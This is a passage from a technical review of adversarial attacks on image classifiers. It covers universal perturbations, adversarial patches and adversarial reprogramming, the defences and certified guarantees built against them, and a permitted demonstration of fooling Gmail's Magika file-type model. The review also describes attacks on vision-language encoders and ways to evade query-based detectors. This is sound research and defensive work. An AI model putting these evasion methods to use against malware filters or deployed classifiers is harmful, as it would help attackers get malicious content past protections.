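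In *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) report that ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave no protection against universal perturbations of size 16. They attribute this to the perturbations being larger than researchers usually consider. Their alternative, fictitious play, treats training as a game in which, each round, the attacker fits a new universal perturbation to the network and the developer then trains the network on all the perturbations so far. They tested it with perturbations of size 16 on CIFAR-10, 8 on CIFAR-100 and 24 on ImageNet, always using a perturbation that the network had not been trained on. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack was almost as high as on clean images.

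When Mummadi and colleagues ran fictitious play on CIFAR-10, however, it gave a worse combination of accuracy and robustness than ordinary adversarial training. They tried perturbation sizes from 2 to 26 in training, which may explain why adversarial training did so much better in their tests. The results in both papers concern changes spread over the whole image and limited in the L∞ norm. They are evidence that robustness can extend to larger changes of the same kind, which is compatible with the failure on MNIST backgrounds.

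### Training against patches

Pérolat and colleagues also used fictitious play to defend networks against round patches. The patches covered about 13% of the image on CIFAR-100 (a diameter of 0.4 times the image's width) and about 20% on ImageNet (half the width). The defended networks were much more accurate under attack than undefended ones, and on CIFAR-100 they lost only a little accuracy on clean images.

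Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, keep a collection of 1,000 patches and update it throughout training. For each training image, they draw five patches at random, take the one that does the most damage, and improve it with five gradient steps. They train the network on the patched image and move the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved version. Each patch has its own target label so that the patches don't all exploit the same weakness.

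The main test used Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel pictures, and patches of 24 by 24 pixels, which cover 14% of the picture. Metzen and colleagues ran four attacks against each network:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy when the attack starts from random noise | Accuracy under the worst of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55% | 3% | 2% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 57% | 6% | 6% |
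| Shared adversarial training | 58% | 7% | 6% |
| Universal adversarial training | 49% | 41% | 9% |
| Meta adversarial training | 59% | 56% | 53% |

Universal adversarial training, a defence by Shafahi and colleagues, updates a single perturbation alongside the network's weights. It seemed to work when the attacker started from random noise, but accuracy fell to 9% when the attacker started from a piece of a real picture. Testing only with noise starts would have greatly overstated its robustness. Meta adversarial training has a similar weakness if its own patches start from noise, with accuracy of 23% under the worst attack.

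Metzen and colleagues also tested a traffic-light detector. A patch covering 0.45% of the image lowered its average precision, a score that falls with both missed lights and false detections, from 0.41 to 0.09. The score fell mostly because the undefended detector detected lights that did not exist. With the best version of meta adversarial training, the score under attack was 0.38. The patches were digital, which gives the attacker more control than a printed patch would.

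### Refitting the attack after the defence

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* describes a defence that needs no universal perturbations for training. It relies on the observation that, in targeted attacks, the perturbation concentrates activity in a few neurons in the network's deep layers. The developer alters clean images to produce the same concentration and trains the network to label them correctly, using at most 5% of the original training data. Accuracy on clean images falls by about 2 percentage points.

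| Perturbation | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, L∞ size 10, seven networks | 79.4% → 2.8% | 12.6% → 69.3% |
| Targeted patch, 2% of the area, six networks | 60.1% → 1.4% | 23.2% → 68.5% |
| Targeted, L∞ size 15, one network | 91.3% → 11.5% | 2.7% → 36.4% |
| Untargeted, six networks | 90.7% → 30.0% | 9.2% → 62.6% |

The third row directly tests carry-over, because the developer had prepared the network only for size 10. Most of the attacks failed to produce the target label, but the network was still wrong on nearly two-thirds of the images.

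All of these perturbations were fitted to the networks before the repair, but an attacker with access to a repaired network can fit a new one. When the researchers did this with an L∞ bound of 10, the targeted attack succeeded on 23.6% of images on average, ranging from 5.8% to 40.9% across networks. Accuracy under attack was 48.6%. The repair still helps, but much less than in the first row. The researchers did not refit patches, so the 1.4% in the second row is weak evidence about an attacker who can adapt a patch to the defence.

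Overestimates of this kind are common. Gilmer and colleagues cite three papers that together showed that 18 earlier defences were weaker than reported. They also describe a warning sign they call hardness inversion, in which a defence seems to do better against an attacker with more freedom. That attacker could always copy the more restricted one, so such a result means that the attack the researchers used was too weak.

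### A guarantee against patches

A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that no patch of a certain size can change the label. PatchCleanser, one of the methods covered in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), does this by hiding parts of the image:

1. Choose a set of masks, or blank rectangles, such that at least one of them completely covers the patch wherever it is.
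2. Classify the image once under each mask. If all the labels agree, output that label.
3. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority label and add every other mask to it in turn. If the label never changes, output it.
4. If no minority label passes this test, output the majority label.

Suppose an image of a cat consists of four squares in a row, and a patch can cover one of them. An attacker puts a "toaster" patch on the third square. The defence masks each square in turn. The classifier labels the image "toaster" under the three masks that leave the patch visible and "cat" under the mask that hides it. Because "cat" is the minority label, the defence keeps the third square masked and adds each of the other masks in turn. The patch is hidden in all of these pictures, and if the classifier labels them all "cat", the defence outputs "cat".

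The attacker might instead design a patch that works only when the first square is blank. "Toaster" is then the minority label. Adding the mask over the third square hides the patch, and the classifier labels the image "cat" again, so the defence outputs the majority label, "cat".

To certify the image, the developer classifies the clean version under each of the four masks and each of the six pairs of masks. If all ten answers are "cat", no patch on any one square can change the final output. The mask that covers the patch produces the same picture as it would from the clean image, whatever the patch contains, and the developer has already checked that picture.

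The proof needs a limit on the patch's area but not on how much each covered pixel changes, so it holds even if the attacker can use any valid colour. A limit on pixel changes alone would not be enough. If the attacker changes every pixel by just 1/255, some altered pixels remain visible under every mask, and none of the masked pictures matches one the developer has checked. The same happens if the attacker changes only a few pixels but scatters them across the image. The guarantee does cover patches fitted to one particular image as well as universal ones.

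For a square patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, PatchCleanser has a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1%. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no such patch can change the label. The remaining images have no such guarantee, but a patch won't necessarily fool the classifier on them.

A second family of certified defences uses voting. Suppose a classifier labels one vertical strip of the image at a time, each 19 pixels wide, and casts one vote for each of the 224 possible starting columns, with strips wrapping around at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. In the worst case, all 50 votes switch from the right label to the runner-up, so the right label is certain to win if it leads by more than 100 votes on the clean image.

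Recent work has extended both approaches. *CertMask* (2025) aims to cover all possible patch positions with an optimal set of masks, and *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies a classifier's top few labels instead of only the first. *MRCert* (2026) still uses two methods from 2024 as its state-of-the-art comparisons, the mask-based PatchCURE and a voting method from CrossCert.

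### Detecting reprogramming from a user's queries

A patch guarantee helps little against adversarial reprogramming because there is no original label to protect, but a user's queries may reveal the attack. An attacker without access to the weights has to estimate gradients by submitting many nearly identical pictures. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, use this similarity to identify the attacker.

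Their detector stores each user's queries. A small network converts every picture into 256 numbers, and the detector compares each new query with the 50 most similar ones from the same user. If the average distance is below a threshold, it raises an alarm, and the model's owner can block the account. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold so that ordinary ImageNet pictures in random order would trigger an alarm 0.1% of the time.

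Researchers tested a detector against attacks that reprogrammed two ImageNet classifiers to grade diabetic eye disease and recognise types of skin lesion. The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can judge the next one, so it can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. It raised between 83% and 97% of the possible alarms. In one eye-disease experiment, the attacker made 134,400 queries and set off 2,266 alarms. If the attacker had lost an account with each alarm, the attack would have required more than 2,000 accounts.

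An attacker can make fewer queries and trigger fewer alarms by first fitting the program to another model whose weights are available, then using the target model only for final adjustments. In the same eye-disease task, this reduced queries to 26,400 and alarms to 452, while the reprogrammed classifier's accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.3%. Across all experiments of this type, the detector raised 68% to 89% of the possible alarms.

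Zheng and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to avoid it, for example by mixing in unrelated pictures. They also assumed unlimited memory for stored queries, and they measured detection only for the queries used to estimate gradients. If a program fitted elsewhere already works well enough, the attacker can skip those queries and submit only the pictures to be classified. These pictures share the same frame but differ in the middle, and the experiments don't show whether the detector would notice them.

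### What real attackers do

The real attacks that Gilmer and colleagues collected involve large changes. People who stream films illegally have filmed a television screen or hidden a film inside a 360-degree video to get past copyright filters. Spammers misspell words that filters look for and design images containing their advertisements from scratch. Virus writers encrypt the harmful part of a virus and vary the code that decrypts it.

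A harmless example is "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. Users fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. They presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning and did not know how the model worked.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence more systematically in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Apruzzese's slides on the work report that they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harm involving AI, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient computations. They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from a deep-learning system that detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system gave uncertain results for 9,000 samples. The researchers also published screenshots of 100 phishing pages that they classed as evasive.

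This evidence has gaps. An incident database can include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and a successful evasion may leave no trace. Looking at cases where the detector was uncertain also over-represents crude attacks, because a well-fitted perturbation could make the detector classify a phishing page as harmless with high confidence.

Later papers repeat the finding but add little new evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for its statement that no real attacker is known to have used gradients to evade a network intrusion detection system. It attributes this to the fact that outsiders can't access the model's gradients or easily query the model.

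The methods real attackers use support the view that a realistic threat model should allow large changes, but they are not evidence that criminals use universal perturbations of any size. The known methods are mostly tricks that need little or no computation, such as filming a television, which a defence trained against optimised patches may do nothing to stop.

### A demonstration on Gmail's malware filter

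An attacker sometimes has the model's weights. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied Magika, a neural network that Gmail used to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published the model with the same weights that Gmail used. If Magika mistakes a PDF for another type of file, a scanner that does not specialise in PDFs may examine it and miss the malware.

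Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. Nasr and colleagues used gradients to choose a separate set of bytes to change for each file, and kept the file working. Changing up to 13 bytes fooled Magika on 90% of files across seven common formats. They also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own. To do this, they had to remove the file extension, evade older file-type checks, and start with a file that popular antivirus programs did not recognise.

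Researchers carried out this attack as a demonstration, with Gmail's permission and without targeting any users. Nasr and colleagues write that real attackers have very rarely used gradients to cause harm on a production system. The usual explanation, which they repeat, is that an easier method is normally available. They present Magika as an exception because misleading the network that chooses the scanner was easier than disguising malware by hand.

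The number of changed bytes was small, but the threat model did not limit it, since malware only has to keep working. Many file formats allow well over 1,000 bytes to change without affecting how the file works. Nasr and colleagues still counted the changed bytes to show how hard an attack is and to compare defences.

Keeping the weights secret helped only partly. When they trained a second model in the same way and fitted the attack to it, changing 10 bytes fooled the original 35% of the time. Attacks fitted to several such models succeeded almost as often as a direct attack. They then developed a stronger defence with Google's engineers, who deployed it in Gmail. An attacker with large resources has to change 50 bytes to succeed against the new version 20% of the time.

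## The view that a universal perturbation is a shared direction or a dominant signal

According to the geometric account, a universal perturbation works because the boundaries between labels face or curve the same way near most images. A rival account, based on features, is that the perturbation contains a pattern the network responds to more strongly than it responds to the image.

### Boundaries that face the same way

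An image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and a decision boundary is the surface in that space where two labels have equal scores. The smallest perturbation r that changes an image's label meets the boundary at a right angle, as the shortest path from a point to a wall does. The direction of r therefore shows which way the nearby boundary faces.

If these directions had nothing in common from image to image, no single vector could do much better than random noise. In a space of d dimensions, a random vector of length L typically moves a point only about L/√d in any given direction. For a colour image of 225 by 225 pixels, √d is about 390. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs an L2 length of about 20,000 to fool an ImageNet classifier on a typical image, which implies that r has a length of about 50. Their universal perturbations had a length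 of only 2,000.

They looked for shared directions by computing r for many images on CaffeNet, scaling each one to length 1, and making them the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values show how the columns are spread across directions. For a linear classifier with two labels, all the columns are parallel and only one singular value is above zero. If the columns pointed in random directions, the singular values would fall slowly. CaffeNet's fell quickly, so most of the vectors lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images.

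The researchers then drew a random vector from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular directions and tested it on images they had not used to build the matrix. At an L2 length of 2,000, it fooled the network on 38% of them. Random noise of the same length fooled it on 10%, and the perturbation from their optimisation algorithm fooled it on 85%. The subspace explains part of the effect, but the choice of direction within it also matters a lot.

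Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, ran a similar test on handwritten digits. Random vectors from the first five singular directions fooled an ordinary network on 36% of images but an adversarially trained one on only 1.7%. They conclude that the second network has no shared directions. The low fooling rate is weak evidence for this, because adversarial training makes a network resist any perturbation of the size used in training. The second network's singular values also fell more slowly, which is better evidence.

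### Flat and curved boundaries

As the three-point example showed, a vector that pushes one image across a flat boundary pushes an image on the other side further away from it. In their analysis of flat boundaries, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, therefore count an image as fooled if either adding v or subtracting it changes the label. Suppose that every r has length 1 and lies in a subspace of m dimensions. They prove that some v with a length of at most

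√(e · m) / δ, where e ≈ 2.718,

then fools all but a share δ of the images in this sense.

For m = 100 and δ = 0.15, the limit is 110 times the length of r. The perturbation that fooled CaffeNet on 85% of images was about 40 times as long as a typical r, and it did not need both signs. In deep networks, m is usually larger than the number of labels, which for ImageNet would raise the limit to at least about 350 times the length of r. The formula gives only an upper limit, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that flat boundaries cannot fully explain why universal perturbations are so small.

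Their second model has boundaries that curve around the image. An image can cross a flat boundary by moving only one way along a line, but if the boundary curves around the image in the direction v, both v and −v can take the image across it. The sharper the curve, the shorter the distance to the boundary. A small universal perturbation exists if the boundary curves in this way along the same directions for most images.

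To test this, they measured the curvature near 100 CIFAR-10 images for a small network called LeNet, averaged it, and found the most strongly curved directions. Random vectors from the subspace of these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, and they were a fifth as long as random noise would need to be. This fooling rate was comparable to that of their 2016 algorithm, which needs at least 2,000 images, and better than that of random vectors from the subspace of the r vectors. The algorithm's perturbations also lay along strongly curved directions, although it doesn't use curvature.

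Because the subspace contains many different effective vectors, reshuffling the images produces nearly perpendicular perturbations, and a network retrained on ten of them remained vulnerable to new ones.

Gupta and colleagues instead stress how flat the boundaries are. They fitted planes to the boundaries between pairs of digits, and the fit was very good (an R² of at least 0.9) for 38 of 81 pairs. They also computed one perturbation for each class from a linear copy of each network, made by removing its non-linear steps. These perturbations fooled ImageNet networks on 34% to 51% of images. The rate was 46% on VGG-16, compared with 96% for a similar attack that used the real network's gradient at each image. Much of the effect therefore depends on the non-linear steps. The two sets of findings are compatible because a boundary can be almost flat in most directions and sharply curved in a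 few, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found.

### Dominant labels

Geometry may also explain why GoogLeNet gave the same few labels to perturbed images from most classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space, so that moving an image in a shared direction is likely to put it in one of those regions.

They did not measure the regions. The size of the regions also cannot be the whole explanation, because Poursaeed and colleagues moved an average of 52% of images to randomly chosen target labels.

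Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dominant Patterns*, looked for perturbations that determine the label by themselves. Within an L∞ bound of 10, they adjusted the perturbation until the network's scores for a perturbed image were as similar as possible to its scores for the perturbation alone. The table shows the label that each network gave to the finished pattern, and the share of perturbed test images that received the same label:

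| Network | Fitted to ImageNet photographs | Fitted to photographs from another collection, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Sock, 84% | Church, 85% |
| VGG-19 | Common iguana, 93% | Common iguana, 88% |
| ResNet-152 | Theatre curtain, 84% | Theatre curtain, 84% |
| DenseNet-121 | Carton, 78% | Theatre curtain, 74% |

Repeated runs with the same network and photographs gave the same label, so something about the network favours it. But for two of the four networks, the label changed with the photographs, which would not happen if only the size of the regions mattered. Ye and colleagues selected for dominance, so their result shows that a perturbation can dominate the output, not that every universal perturbation does. Their result also depended on the similarity measure, as the share on VGG-19 was only 30% with Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity.

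### The image as noise

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, developed the dominant-feature account by asking which of two inputs determines the output when a network receives their sum. They run the network on the image alone, on the perturbation alone, and on the two added together, and record the logits for all 1,000 classes each time. They then compute the Pearson correlation between the logits c for the sum and the logits a for one of the parts:

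correlation = cov(a, c) / (σₐ · σ_c).

Here cov is the covariance and σ is the standard deviation. The result is 1 if one list is an increasing linear function of the other, and 0 if there is no linear relation.

They first tested this method on pairs of photographs. In one pair, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.19, and the network gave the sum the same label as the first photograph, "wood rabbit". Of 1,000 sums, 445 received the label of one of their two photographs. In 96% of these cases, the label was that of the photograph with the higher correlation.

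Zhang and colleagues then tested a universal perturbation with the target "sea lion" on VGG-19. The logits for the perturbed image correlated strongly with those for the perturbation alone, and hardly at all with those for the clean image. When moderate random noise replaced the perturbation, the correlation with the clean image was 0.91. They conclude that universal perturbations are features and that "images behave like noise to them". An untargeted perturbation dominated the image less strongly. When the perturbation was computed for a single image, the logits for the perturbed image correlated more with those for the clean image than with those for the perturbation, even though the label had changed. This suggests that such a perturbation forms the features of the new class only in combination with its image.

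If images are just noise to the perturbation, it should hardly matter which images the attacker uses to fit it. Zhang and colleagues fitted perturbations for eight target labels to ImageNet photographs and to three unrelated collections of objects and scenes. On GoogLeNet, the share of ImageNet test images that received the target label was between 58.9% and 60.0% for all four collections. Perturbations fitted to plain white images or random noise worked less well, so photographs must supply something that noise does not, perhaps competing features that the perturbation has to overcome. The geometric account can also explain why unrelated photographs work, if they lie near boundaries that face or curve the same way.

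The correlation test covers only the network's final scores. Ye and colleagues compared the activity in each layer of VGG-19 for 10,000 images. With each layer, the activity for the perturbed image became less like the activity for the clean image and more like the activity for the pattern alone. The pattern already dominated by the end of the feature-extraction layers, before the network computed its final scores.

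### Directions that work as features

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, connect the two accounts. They moved images along the strongly curved directions and recorded how the class scores changed. For one CIFAR-10 network, adding a faint diamond-striped pattern changed the label to "frog" almost regardless of the image. The curve of the frog score had nearly the same shape for most images and was only higher or lower overall. This means that the score F is roughly a sum:

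F(x) ≈ G(a) + H(b),

where a is the amount of the pattern in image x and b is everything else in the image. The perturbation changes only a, so its effect on the score hardly depends on b. Subtracting the pattern also led to "frog", which fits a boundary that curves around the image, although the negative of a striped pattern is still striped.

Networks also use these directions to classify ordinary images. When Jetley and colleagues kept only the parts of images that lay along a fairly small number of strongly curved directions, the network could often still classify them. A defender therefore cannot remove the directions without losing accuracy. For example, shrinking images from 227 to 100 pixels across and enlarging them again lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 57.8% to 48.1%. With this resizing in place, per-image perturbations fitted to the original network fooled AlexNet only 42% of the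 time, but they fooled it 88% of the time when scaled to ten times their original length.

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* reports a test that helps distinguish a single direction from a feature. The researchers shifted each perturbation across the image, which changes the vector but preserves the shapes in it. They used ten broad classes, so an attack with no effect would produce the target label about 10% of the time. The success rate of per-image perturbations fell to this level after shifts of more than eight pixels, while universal perturbations kept some of their effect. The researchers also cut universal perturbations into patches, and the most effective patches were those in which a person could best recognise the target class, such as a bird. These results favour the feature account, although a shared subspace might also contain the shifted perturbations.

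But the features predict the class poorly. In another experiment, the researchers gave every training image a random label and added a perturbation that targeted that label. They trained a new network on these images, so it could learn only from the perturbations, and tested it on ordinary images. Accuracy was 74.5% with per-image perturbations and 23.2% with universal ones. It also fell as each perturbation had to work on more images, from 57.4% with 8 images to 21.8% with 32. The universal perturbations seem to contain patterns that trigger one network's label but little that would help another network recognise the class.

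### Vulnerable parts of recent vision encoders

Many recent vision-language models use an image encoder that divides the image into patches. In each layer, attention weights determine how much information each patch takes from every other patch, and value vectors contain that information. Kim, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Doubly-Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, fitted universal perturbations to disturb one of these components in the early, middle or late third of the layers. They then asked two models to name the main object in each image. The table shows how often the perturbation changed the answer substantially:

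| Component disturbed | Layers | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Early | 65.8% | 45.1% |
| Attention weights | Middle | 88.3% | 67.5% |
| Attention weights | Late | 29.7% | 20.4% |
| Value vectors | Early | 65.5% | 62.7% |
| Value vectors | Middle | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| Value vectors | Late | 36.2% | 66.4% |
| Value vectors | All | 21.8% | 40.5% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the value vectors in the middle layers are the most vulnerable part. Their results also depend on how well the optimiser handles each objective, since disturbing the value vectors in all layers worked much worse than disturbing only those in the middle. The measure of disturbance also matters. On a set of science questions, an attack on LLaVA-1.5's middle value vectors succeeded 98% of the time with cosine distance but only 34% of the time with squared differences.

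A revised version of the paper includes plots of the value vectors before and after the attack. In some layers, including one in the newer model Qwen2.5-VL, the vectors for different images look nearly the same once the perturbation is present. One would expect this if the perturbation dominates, but the researchers judged the similarity from plots and did not measure it. On a general test of questions about images, the attack lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 80.0 to 0.3, but Qwen2.5-VL's only from 78.8 to 42.8. Qwen2.5-VL's remaining score does not prove that information about the image survived, because a model can guess some answers from the question alone.

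Two attacks on single images, both from 2026 papers, also target specific parts of the encoder. *V-Attack* targets value features because information about the whole image obscures local detail in the usual patch features. *VEAttack* disturbs the patch features instead of the single feature that summarises the image.

The appearance of the perturbations gives some evidence for the feature account. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports that many universal perturbations for the image-text model CLIP resemble buildings mixed with nonsense lettering. Encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures produced perturbations that looked like such pictures.

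### When the output still depends on the input

Both accounts can explain why one perturbation changes the labels of many images, but they differ on how much the image still matters. If the perturbation dominates completely, the output should be the same for every image, as it nearly is with the "iguana" pattern. Complete dominance cannot explain the frame of Li and colleagues, which made a model give different answers for different classes of image. It also cannot explain the counting frame of Elsayed and colleagues, because the classifier would give every picture the same label if the white squares had no effect on its output.

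In the geometric account, the input can have more influence on the new label, because images start in different places and the same perturbation can move them across different decision boundaries. But this account doesn't explain why the new labels should follow a rule that the attacker chose, such as one based on the number of squares.

Jetley and colleagues tested their formula on ordinary images, but suppose it also holds for the counting frame, so that the frame acts as a simple shared direction and adds a fixed amount to each score. Suppose also that each square raises the score for "ostrich" by 2 and the score for "white shark" by 1. If the frame puts "white shark" 5 ahead before any squares are added, the label is "white shark" with up to four squares and "ostrich" with six or more. The label now depends on the number of squares, but only because the squares already affected the two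 scores differently. If each square raised both scores equally, adding a fixed amount to each score could not make the label depend on the count. The frame would have to change how the scores respond to the squares.

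## The view that a universal perturbation is a program

Elsayed and colleagues called their counting frame a program because they wanted to control what the network does, not which label it outputs.

### A frozen network with a function at each end

Let g be the task the attacker wants done, such as taking a small picture and returning the number of squares in it. The network f cannot compute g directly, because it accepts only large images and returns only ImageNet labels. The attacker therefore adds a function at each end. An input function turns the small picture into an image that the network accepts, and an output function turns the network's label into an answer. In the notation of *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, a later theoretical paper, the attacker wants

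h_out(f(h_in(x̃))) ≈ g(x̃)

for the small pictures x̃ that the task involves. The weights of f stay the same throughout.

Without further conditions, this definition has a trivial solution. The input function could count the squares itself and pass the network a photograph of the matching fish. If there were three squares, the network would label the photograph "white shark" and the output function would return "three", but the network would have done none of the counting. Elsayed and colleagues write that the two functions could be any consistent transformation, but the ones they used are too simple to count. The input function places the small picture in the middle of a fixed frame, and the output function is a list of ten labels and their meanings. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* also describes both functions as simple and requiring little computation.

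The input function consists of two formulas:

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

X_adv = X̃ + P

The formula for P is the one given earlier, and the mask M keeps the middle of the frame at zero. X̃ is a 299-by-299 image with the small picture in the middle and zeros everywhere else, so adding P pastes the picture into the frame. To find W, the attacker minimises the average loss given earlier, here with the penalty on large weights written out:

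−log Pr(h(y) | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²

The label mapping h runs in the opposite direction to h_out. It can assign several ImageNet labels to the same answer, but in the experiments by Elsayed and colleagues each answer had only one label. They set λ to 0.01 for counting and 0.05 for digits.

### An example with four squares

The counting pictures have room for 16 squares, each 9 pixels wide with a black edge. Take a picture with four of them. The input function places it in the middle of the frame, which leaves a border of about 131 pixels on every side. The network then computes a probability for each of its 1,000 labels. The first ten labels stand for the counts from one to ten:

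| Count | Label | Count | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tench | 6 | Electric ray |
| 2 | Goldfish | 7 | Stingray |
| 3 | White shark | 8 | Cock |
| 4 | Tiger shark | 9 | Hen |
| 5 | Hammerhead | 10 | Ostrich |

The right label is "tiger shark". Suppose the network gives it a probability of 0.02 early in the fit. Without the penalty, the loss for this picture is −ln(0.02) ≈ 3.9. The attacker computes how this loss changes with each number in W, averages the result with those for the other pictures in the batch, and adjusts the frame.

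Making "tiger shark" more likely for every picture soon stops reducing the loss, because the correct label for a picture with five squares is "hammerhead". If all ten counts are equally common, the lowest average loss a frame can reach without using the squares is ln(10) ≈ 2.3, which comes from giving each of the ten labels a probability of 0.1. No more than 10% of the answers are then right. To lower the loss further, the frame has to make the label depend on the squares.

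For the three Inception networks, fitting the frame took 100,000 steps of 200 pictures each, or 20 million pictures in all. Only 58,650 different pictures are possible, so each was used at least 340 times on average, and the counting test probably contained very few that had not been used to fit the frame.

### Results on six networks

Elsayed and colleagues fitted a separate frame for each of six ImageNet classifiers and each task. The tasks were counting squares, reading MNIST digits and sorting CIFAR-10 pictures into their ten classes. They repeated the last two with the pixels of each picture shuffled into a scrambled order. The table gives the share of correct answers, on separate test images for every task except counting:

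| Network | Counting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Shuffled MNIST | Shuffled CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93% | 97.5% | 69.1% | 97.1% | 55.8% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.5% | 66.8% | 97.2% | 56.2% |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 99.94% | 97.4% | 67.2% | 96.8% | 55.1% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63% | 95.3% | 62.1% | 96.9% | 56.2% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43% | 96.6% | 63.0% | 96.8% | 56.1% |
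| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66% | 95.0% | 58.6% | 97.2% | 56.1% |

Random guessing would give about 10% in every column. The CIFAR-10 results are much better than that but far below the 95% of an ordinary classifier trained for the task. Elsayed and colleagues compare them with those of typical fully connected networks, a simple design that doesn't use information about which pixels are neighbours.

Overfitting is not the main reason for the low CIFAR-10 scores. Accuracy on the images used for fitting was only 60% to 73%, between 1 and 4 percentage points higher than on the test images. Either no frame can make these networks do the task well, or better frames exist and the optimiser did not find them. Elsayed and colleagues say they cannot tell which.

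A digit with its pixels shuffled no longer looks like a digit or like anything in a photograph. Four of the six networks still classified shuffled digits slightly more accurately than ordinary ones. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that similarity between the new images and the original photographs cannot fully explain why reprogramming works.

Shuffling lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13 points for Inception V3 but only 2 for ResNet V2 50. It also nearly removed the differences between the networks. Shuffling destroys the local patterns, such as edges, that these networks detect, so any advantage one network has in recognising them would disappear. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the researchers tuned the optimiser's settings for each network on the shuffled pictures but used the same settings for all six networks on the ordinary ones.

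They also tried to reprogram a version of Inception V3 that had undergone adversarial training. It read digits with 97.52% accuracy, compared with 97.53% for the ordinary version. Elsayed and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the defence failed:

- The attacker wants to give the network a new task, not cause a specific mistake.
- The program can be much larger than the perturbations used in adversarial training.
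- The defence may work only on the kind of data the network was trained on.

Their experiments don't distinguish between these reasons. They could have tested whether size was responsible by trying a faint program on the same network, but they tried faint programs only on the ordinary version. Networks with random weights were mostly much harder to reprogram than trained ones.

### Smaller, fainter and hidden programs

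The frame in the counting experiment fills nearly the whole image. Elsayed and colleagues tested how much of this area is necessary by fitting smaller programs that made Inception V3 classify digits. A program covering 55% of the image's pixels reached 96% accuracy, one covering 24% reached 95%, and one covering 5% reached 83%. The smallest program still has about 4,500 pixels, nearly six times as many as the digit it surrounds.

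They then limited the L∞ norm of the program to 3%, 6% or 10% of the pixel values. If these are percentages of the full 0-to-255 scale, the limits are about 8, 15 and 26, and the tightest is slightly below the bound of 10 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used for their universal perturbations.

The version hidden inside a photograph, mentioned earlier, uses these formulas:

P_X = α · tanh(shuffle(X̃) + W ⊙ shuffle(M))

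X_adv = clip(photograph + P_X)

The number α limits the size of the change. The shuffle rearranges the pixels of the digit and the mask in the same way, so the program fills exactly the pixels that the digit does not use. The photograph, like the program, is a fixed part of the input, and only the faint, scrambled digit changes from one query to the next.

Elsayed and colleagues tried the same three limits here. In the six tests with faint or hidden programs, accuracy ranged from 77% to 96%, compared with 97.5% for the unrestricted program. A large program helps, but a small one can be enough for an easy task. They did not report the same tests for CIFAR-10, where even the unrestricted programs got about a third of the answers wrong.

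### Why they call it a program

Elsayed and colleagues reason that because one perturbation makes the model perform a new task on every input, it can be "considered a program for the new task".

They also explain why changing only the input can have such a large effect. Each unit in a network's first layer multiplies the input values x by weights w, adds them up and adds a constant b, called a bias. With a perturbation p, the result is

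w · (x + p) + b = w · x + (w · p + b).

Adding the perturbation therefore has the same effect as changing the bias from b to w · p + b. In the convolutional networks that Elsayed and colleagues attacked, units of a given type normally share the same bias across the image, but the perturbation can effectively give them a different bias at each position.

A program is thus equivalent to a limited change to the network's parameters. Elsayed and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks learned common tasks well when training could change their parameters in only a few directions. Other work they cite found that, as an input moves along a line, the number of different output patterns it can produce may grow exponentially with the number of layers. Both findings make it more plausible that a limited change could produce a new function in a nonlinear network.

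We can also use the same equation to describe fitting the frame as a restricted form of ordinary training, in which the attacker adjusts first-layer biases on labelled examples. Engineers routinely adapt a trained network to a new task by changing some of its parameters, and they don't usually call the changed parameters a program. The attack is unusual because the attacker makes the change through the input, without permission to alter the network.

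### Weird machines

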